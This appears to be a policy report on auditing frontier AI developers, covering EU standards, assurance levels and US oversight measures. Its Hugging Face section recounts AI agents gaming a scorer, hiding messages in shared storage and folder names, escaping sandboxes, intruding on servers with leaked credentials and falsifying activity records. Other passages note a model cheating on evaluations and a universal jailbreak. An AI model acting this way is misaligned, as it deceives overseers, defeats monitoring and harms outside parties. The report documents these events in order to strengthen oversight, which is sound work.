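**Security of model weights.** The Code requires developers to register every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, restrict who can reach them, and review that access at least every six months. Developers must also check the backgrounds of staff and contractors with potential access, and isolate models to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out. Most of these measures come from ordinary computer security, where practice is much more settled than in AI safety. These requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

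**Internal use of models.** The Code's rule about acceptable risk applies to developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so in principle it covers internal use. However, a developer need not complete a full risk assessment until the model is about to reach the market. Until then, it may rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training computation, and deepen them if the results are worrying. A model that never reaches the market could therefore receive much less scrutiny than one that does.

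ARI would apply the same safety and assurance duties to internal and external use. Developers would also send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far AI was automating their research, including the state of human oversight, and report material changes within four business days. Practice is least settled in this area. The proposal depends on metrics that an examiner can check, but the most obvious ones can mislead. For instance, the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of whether a person understood the code before the company ran it.

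**Incident response.** Under existing rules, developers should report serious incidents, but the deadlines differ between the Code, California and New York. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must update the report at least every four weeks while the incident continues and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

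The Code requires developers to have suitable processes and resources for responding to incidents, and to withdraw or restrict a model where necessary. But it sets no maximum time for shutting a model down and requires no rehearsal. A private standard could add both requirements now, since neither depends on a scientific advance. For example, an auditor could ask the company on an ordinary working day to revoke an agent's access to all outside systems, and measure how long it takes.

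**Decision rights.** In the EU GPAI Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues divide responsibility for risk four ways. A committee of the board, or an independent body, can oversee the company's system for managing risk. Executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run those businesses, monitors the risks, and an internal auditor or similar person reports on whether the system is adequate. Banks divide responsibility in much the same way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) responds to uncertainty about this part of the Code with a detailed checklist. The Code requires the company to explain how it decided to proceed, but it leaves out an important power, a veto over releases for the executive who monitors risk.

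**Records.** Developers must keep technical documents for at least ten years after a model reaches the market, and incident records for at least five years. They must also record key decisions and their reasons for choosing a particular method. Management standards have long included record-keeping, so this part needs little invention. The value of the records depends on when the company writes them. A memo from the day before a release recording the safety team's objections is far better evidence than a justification written for the auditor six months later.

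### A worked example: theft of model weights

A law or framework might include a promise of "adequate protection against model theft", but an auditor cannot test that phrase as it stands. The clause below is a testable version. The threat it describes and most of its controls follow the Code, while the test, pass mark and review date are illustrative.

| Part of the clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
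| Threat | A criminal group tries to copy the weights of an unreleased model. It has ten experienced professionals, several months, up to €1 million and established tools for attacking networks, but no access to the company when it starts. |
| Required control | The developer registers every stored copy of the weights, encrypts it with at least 256-bit security, and decrypts it only in temporary memory for approved work. Staff need more than a password to get access. The developer reviews all access rights every six months. |
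| Test | Once a year, an outside team with the same skills, budget and starting position spends 12 weeks trying to steal a decoy file that the developer protects exactly as it protects the weights. A second team searches for copies missing from the register. |
| Pass mark | The attackers obtain no usable part of the decoy. Security staff detect within 24 hours any intrusion into a system that holds weights. The search finds no unregistered copy. |
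| Review date | The standard-setter reviews the clause after 12 months, or within 30 days of a confirmed theft from any frontier developer. |

Two competent auditors should now reach similar results, and a developer knows what to build. But the clause still depends on judgment, much of which the standard-setter now has to make.

The choice of attacker matters most. The Code requires developers to defend against at least outside groups of this kind and hostile insiders, and to consider other attackers they expect. An employee with legitimate access would need a separate clause, because the test assumes attackers start outside. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more than €1 million. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the Code mentions as relevant guidance, describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable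 states. If the model could help someone build a weapon, passing the clause in the table might provide very little assurance.

The test is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a real group of this kind had a one-in-five chance of stealing the weights, a single test would miss the weakness 80% of the time, and four independent tests would all miss it about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). To rule out a success rate of 20% or more with 95% confidence, the developer would need 14 failed attacks in a row, at a cost of up to €14 million. A sensible auditor would therefore look at how the attackers failed, because being stopped at the first barrier is much stronger evidence of security than running out of time at the last one.

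Some developers will want to use different controls. The Code allows this if the alternative achieves the same objective, which is reasonable because companies' systems differ, but someone has to decide whether the alternative meets that test. Every restriction on access to the weights also slows down researchers, including safety researchers. The review date is a compromise too, because developers would have no time to comply with a clause that changed every month, while a clause that lasted five years would miss new methods of attack.

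### How a private standard gains legal effect

A private standard is not binding on its own. A legislature can write it into a statute or make it a condition of a licence, so that violating it is illegal. A government can also require its suppliers to follow it. The EU generally prefers to keep standards voluntary but give companies a legal advantage for following them.

The law states the essential requirements in broad terms. The Commission then asks the European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to turn them into technical specifications. For AI, CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials attend the meetings and can identify problems early, but do not draft the text. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the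 standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect.

A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a *presumption of conformity*. For example, if the law requires a good quality management system and a company follows the harmonised standard for one, authorities must presume that the company complies unless they can prove otherwise. A company that uses another method can also comply, but it has to show that it does. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a quality management standard doesn't create a presumption that the company meets cybersecurity requirements.

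Some European product laws also let a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards assess its own product, without an outside check. For a product that contains high-risk AI, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Without an outside auditor, a mistake in the standard could pass into the product.

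Harmonised standards could in principle cover frontier models too, because Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models. But the standards now being prepared are for "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a bridge until standards for general-purpose models exist.

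The Code has a weaker legal position. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission calls it an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance and promises signatories a lighter administrative burden. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office can therefore accept the Code as a sensible method and still find that a developer applied it badly or overlooked a risk.

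The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that don't sign have the same duties under the AI Act but must show by other means that they meet them.

The original AI Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The 2026 amendment removed this power, but the Commission must still assess whether a code covers the legal duties, publish its assessment and monitor results.

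The Code's weaker status is appropriate given how little experts know about setting safety thresholds. If authorities had to presume that a developer's thresholds were safe because it had followed an agreed procedure, they would bear the burden of proof on the question experts understand least. A presumption would be easier to defend for records, incident reports or basic protection of model weights. A standard-setter could start with those and leave thresholds to case-by-case review.

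### The state of the European standards

The Commission has asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The work fell behind schedule, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee feared the faster procedure would undermine consensus.

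Lawmakers then postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. In the recitals to the amendment, the European Union (2026) cited the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. A government that relies on private standards may therefore have to delay its own rules when those standards are late.

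The first of the standards to gain legal effect was EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that companies using the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system.

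The Commission wanted a new standard because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match Article 17. For example, Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the regulation, and neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 supplies one, according to a presentation by BSI (2026), the British standards body. BSI sells EN 18286 and so has an interest in pointing out the difference, but the Commission had reached the same conclusion. A company certified to either ISO standard can therefore still lack something the law requires.

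EN 18286, a process standard for high-risk AI systems, gives a provider of hiring software a clearer way to comply. It changes little for a frontier developer, despite the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything", because it has no threshold for biological weapons and no test for loss of control. The process for writing the remaining standards is also under scrutiny. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

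## What an independent audit could examine

A compliance audit can check whether a developer followed a standard or safety framework, and an adequacy assessment can judge whether following it is enough.

### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose an invented developer, Tarn, makes four promises in its framework. Before each public release, it will ask the model 300 questions about dangerous biology. If the model gets more than 70% right, Tarn will add a filter that blocks risky answers. A committee will review the score and sign a record of its decision. Tarn will also encrypt the weights of all its models.

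Tarn passes a compliance audit just after a release. The auditor finds that the test log contains all 300 questions and a score of 64%, so the framework required no filter. The auditor also confirms that the committee met, saw the score and signed, and that Tarn encrypted the weights.

An adequacy assessor would fail Tarn, even though the company has kept every promise. Nearly all the test questions cover textbook knowledge, and none requires the model to work out why an experiment failed, which is the help a novice would probably need most. Tarn did not let the model search the web during the test, although its customers can let it do so. Tarn gives no reason in its framework for setting the threshold at 70% rather than 50%. The framework also covers only public releases, but Tarn's engineers have spent months working with a stronger model that has no filters and can reach most of the company's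 network.

Conversely, a company with a very cautious framework would fail a strict compliance audit if its committee met a day late, even though the delay would put nobody in more danger.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argued for compliance audits, which Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning. Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy because the company has already written the criteria. An adequacy assessor has to supply some of the criteria, since no standard yet sets how much help with a weapon is too much. ARI still wants examiners to assess both compliance and adequacy from the start. It would have the government do this, possibly adding accredited private verifiers later.

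METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has done something close to an adequacy assessment. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall level of risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The review did not show that the risk was high, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true.

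### What an auditor would look at

An auditor can draw a wrong conclusion about a company from an accurate finding about one part of it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and think auditors should examine the whole organisation to avoid it. An auditor who tested only Tarn's public model would miss the more dangerous model inside the company. Settings can also change after a test, so customers no longer use the system the auditor tested. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may help with a harmful task when an agent splits it into harmless-looking steps. A company may also protect its public product well but leave the machines that store its model weights exposed.

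The table applies this to Tarn.

| Object of the audit | A question for Tarn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How much could it help a novice make a pathogen if the safeguards failed? | A version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, the auditor's own tests |
| Deployed system | Do customers get the model and settings that the auditor tested? | Filter settings, records of changes, automated monitoring of the live product |
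| Security | Could a thief reach the weights without going through the public product? | Attempted break-ins, access records, an inventory of machines |
| Internal use | What can the stronger model do on the network, and who is watching? | Agents' activity logs, records of computing use, incident reports, interviews with engineers |
| Decisions | Has the committee ever delayed a release? | Minutes, records of exceptions, interviews with staff who objected |

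Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. An interview may reveal something the committee's minutes left out, such as that the sales team had already announced the launch date. An engineer may misremember a test, but the auditor can run it again. All of this evidence goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing matters that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, adding a review after a major release or serious incident, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically.

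Giving auditors access to a company's secrets creates more targets for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Models can also act beyond a test's intended boundaries, as OpenAI (2026) reported had happened in tests run by two of its outside partners. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from company mergers, where a small team examines confidential documents in an isolated "clean room". The room should also prevent the developer from watching the tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train its next model on them.

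One proposal is for auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Tarn could still refuse to show its activity logs, but it could not then receive a clean report on internal use.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal activity. Grey-box access is between the two. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates are the paper's forecasts from January 2026.

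| Level | Duration | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; the model's reasoning; written statements from the company | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
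| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee; protected records of computing use | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections of hardware and buildings at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Now suppose that Tarn ran its biology test five times and reported only the lowest score, and that it is secretly training another model.

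At AAL-1, a small team runs its own private tests on the public model and tries to get past the safeguards. It would probably find that the model can explain why an experiment failed, which makes the 64% much less reassuring. This level can reveal dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. For everything else, the team mostly relies on what the company tells it. It would not learn about the other four runs, and it would learn about the internal model only if Tarn mentioned it.

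An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests. It would find that 64% was unusually low, ask for the logs and discover the other runs. Engineers would probably mention the internal model in interviews, since they use it every day. The auditor also checks that the model customers use is the one it tested. These methods can detect negligence, selective reporting and differences between policy and practice, but only in the areas the auditor samples. A company could still hide something through careful, sustained concealment, so the auditor might miss the secret training run.

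At AAL-3, several accredited auditors can look anywhere, and they follow major decisions as the company makes them. They also check how the company used its computing power. If Tarn's declared projects explained only 80% of its chips' computing use, the auditors would ask about the rest and find the secret run. But they assume that the monitoring works, so if Tarn had tampered with the software that counts computing use, the numbers would add up despite the secret run.

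AAL-4 is for a company that might try to deceive its auditors. Separate teams with no shared tools check each other's results, inspectors arrive with little notice, and specialists take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can be rewarded for reporting hidden computing. These measures should expose even a fairly small secret project, although nobody can rule out a new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

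They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company could be, for example, one that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best then available. Tarn would need AAL-2 if it met that test and AAL-1 if it trailed slightly further behind. They do not yet recommend the two higher levels for anyone, because AAL-3 is at best very difficult today and AAL-4 is infeasible. They do want leading companies to start pilots.

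The recommended minimum, AAL-1, is low for a company like Tarn because it reveals little about internal use, and a developer outside the leading group could still have a dangerous internal model. A higher level would make the findings more certain, but wouldn't by itself make the auditor ask better questions. An AAL-4 auditor that asked only about compliance could establish almost beyond doubt that Tarn gives its models 300 questions about textbook biology, but not whether those questions adequately test if the models are dangerous.

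### Evaluations that are not quite audits

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave METR roughly AAL-1 access, supplying the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR tried to estimate the length of software task the model could complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model cheated often, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. It was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in the company's safety framework.

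This looks like an audit, since an outsider compared a model with a stated criterion. Confidentiality does not disqualify it, because financial auditors keep secrets too. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had reviewed the text only for confidentiality and that no conclusion had changed, but it rightly told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because a good report is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked a bad one. METR had been similarly modest about its earlier work, which *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes as informal pilots.

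Anyone can produce a public ranking of models' behaviour by putting the public versions of several models through the same scenarios and publishing how often each one cheats. No developer can veto the result, and customers can use it to compare products. But the tester sees no records, internal models or decisions, and doesn't check developers' claims about their practices. The ranking is therefore an evaluation and cannot replace an audit, though a bad score could justify one.

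A government institute has more authority and may have more access, yet its test can also fall short of an audit. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards on a range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly verify the final configuration. The flaw it found was real, but it was in a version the public would never use, so an auditor reporting on the released product would have needed to repeat the attack on the released version.

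### The break-in at Hugging Face

An investigation after an incident starts from known harm instead of a company's claims. The most detailed example so far concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must break in through that flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which should have isolated them from one another and from the internet, but the agents could all install software through a shared store called Artifactory.

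According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents soon began to leave notes too. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed this traffic and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity made Artifactory crash. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the vulnerabilities it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents had not realized how much the communication between agents mattered.

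On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages, this time in folder names, and reached the internet again. Two days later, one agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

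OpenAI then invited an outside investigation by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The credits alone are within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit, which suggests that the estimates are too low for events on this scale.

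The visit was planned to last two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 records, found by searching for any agent that had used the board. METR then significantly expanded and revised its report. An auditor who accepts a sample chosen by the company can easily study the wrong thing, even if the company chose it in good faith.

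### What METR found and could not check

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw.

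Within hours, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring system would read their records and reject a flag obtained this way. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together on ways to deceive the scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The effort was unnecessary because OpenAI had not turned on the check they were trying to defeat.

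The finding about motive shows why an outside investigation is useful. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarized OpenAI's first account as saying that the agents were trying to steal solutions. A developer that believed this might only hide the solutions better, which would do little to stop agents from trying to deceive the system that grades them.

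METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the evidence. The agents had developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and had used it to put false entries in at least 96 of the records. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but skilful falsifications would have been harder to detect.

METR tested whether its data were complete by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR could not read 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long or close to it, in six days, so it delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and its summaries tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.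 METR could not rule out that the model had lied.

OpenAI had closed off its internal research model, even to its own researchers, so METR could not query it or repeat the events with one condition changed. METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its findings.

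The largest gaps came from the agreed scope. OpenAI and METR settled on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July and why. Nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. METR did not investigate the message boards in May or the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or plans to prevent a repeat. It also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, although it had argued a day before the agreement that this was among the main questions for such an investigation. OpenAI released its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and METR had not seen it beforehand.

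Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an online post about the findings, objected to these limits. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. That goes too far, since METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and described its own limitations in detail. But the critics are right that the scope was limited. METR established much of what the agents did, but it had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI had been careful enough, a question that a compliance or adequacy audit would have covered.

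The episode also shows how little an evaluation of one model can reveal about a company. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. METR found OpenAI's monitoring of internal use reassuring, partly because OpenAI had told it about earlier incidents, but warned that a pre-release evaluation could not show whether models were learning to evade that monitoring. Less than a month later, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had escaped, and most of them ran on a model the evaluation did not cover. An AAL-2 auditor with access to past incidents might have seen the report from May and asked what had changed. An AAL-3 auditor could have questioned the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

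### Reviewers inside the companies

Outside review has moved from testing products towards examining how companies work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. In 2026, METR also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. One of its researchers spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system, and a team from METR and Redwood later spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Such tests provide better evidence about a safeguard than a document describing it, but they cover only a small part of an organisation.

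In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and access to researchers, depending on the task. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

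Apollo Research has the assignment that most resembles an audit. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The blogger Zvi reports the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Zvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

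Anthropic has given one evaluator, METR, more access than others. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Six of its staff use the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

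This access is at least AAL-2 in several respects, and it resembles AAL-3 in giving outsiders a continuing presence. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic has not opened every system and record to them. An arrangement can reach different levels on different measures, so a single grade could hide an important weakness.

In a separate project at Anthropic, METR saw much more than it could publish. Over about 11 weeks, it studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also concluded that much of the increase came from AI itself. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic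 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing the details could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR's own researchers disagreed about parts of the answer. A second team with the same access could check that judgment without publishing the secrets,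 which is one reason AAL-4 calls for several independently selected teams.

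## Oversight in force: voluntary pledges, mandates and auditor registers

METR, Apollo and the other outside reviewers reviewed these companies by invitation, on terms that each company negotiated. During 2026, American governments tried to make outside review more regular. The White House got six companies to promise to hire auditors. Illinois required the largest developers to undergo an annual audit and to find the auditor themselves. California set rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Very little of this has started. The first deadline for hiring an auditor is 31 December 2026, and some of California's rules do not apply until 2029.

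### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop frontier models, did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and federal agencies must use the term under an executive order issued the same day.

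The companies promised to put four layers of protection in place, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They also prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
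3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

These layers could have helped at OpenAI last summer. In June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, but on-call staff let the test continue. An auditor assessing how well detection worked would have had reason to ask what happened to such alerts, and a board committee might have learned the answer before July.

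However, the auditor checks only whether the controls work as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do. The Accord therefore promises something close to a compliance audit, but no assessment of whether the controls are adequate.

The text the companies signed contained no dates, but they agreed on some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the milestones. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is softer, as the White House says only that each company "will aim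 to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord (CNA, 2026).

The order of these steps is awkward because the auditor may arrive a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. It could comment on drafts in the meantime, but an auditor that helps write a company's standards will later be checking its own work. The board committee is then supposed to review compliance within a month of the auditor's arrival. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes between a few weeks and a few months, so the first committee meetings will probably discuss the auditor's plan more than its findings. Stan points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

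The Super Intelligence Force also has to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, so by about the beginning of February. It will have almost no results by then from which to judge whether the Accord works.

The January standards will be internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, but Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies may therefore be reluctant to agree on a demanding common rule, especially one that would delay releases.

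Audit firms have complained that the Accord sets no rules for auditors. They have a commercial interest, because strict rules would keep out cheaper competitors, but others want similar rules. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a September letter in which more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators called for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories want developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want each developer to give several outside groups the same access as its own safety staff. Some signatories sell evaluations too, but the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI also signed.

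The complaint is sound whatever the motives behind it. One company could meet the December deadline by giving a team of specialists desks, access to internal tools and the right to publish, while another could pay a consultancy to read its policies for a week. Both would have hired an independent external auditor, and the public could not easily tell the two arrangements apart.

The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The Accord only suggests that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. The dates agreed in December make the new commitments easier to check than most, because a journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't make it easier to find out whether the auditor is any good.

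### Illinois: a duty to be audited

Illinois went further in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers.

Much of the Act repeats the disclosure laws of California and New York, including their requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Its main duties apply to the same large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up with a very capable model but little revenue would not have to undergo the audit.

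The audit requirement is new. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an analysis from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a large developer must retain an independent third party every year to examine whether it complied with the Act and assess its internal controls for doing so. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and, if not, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

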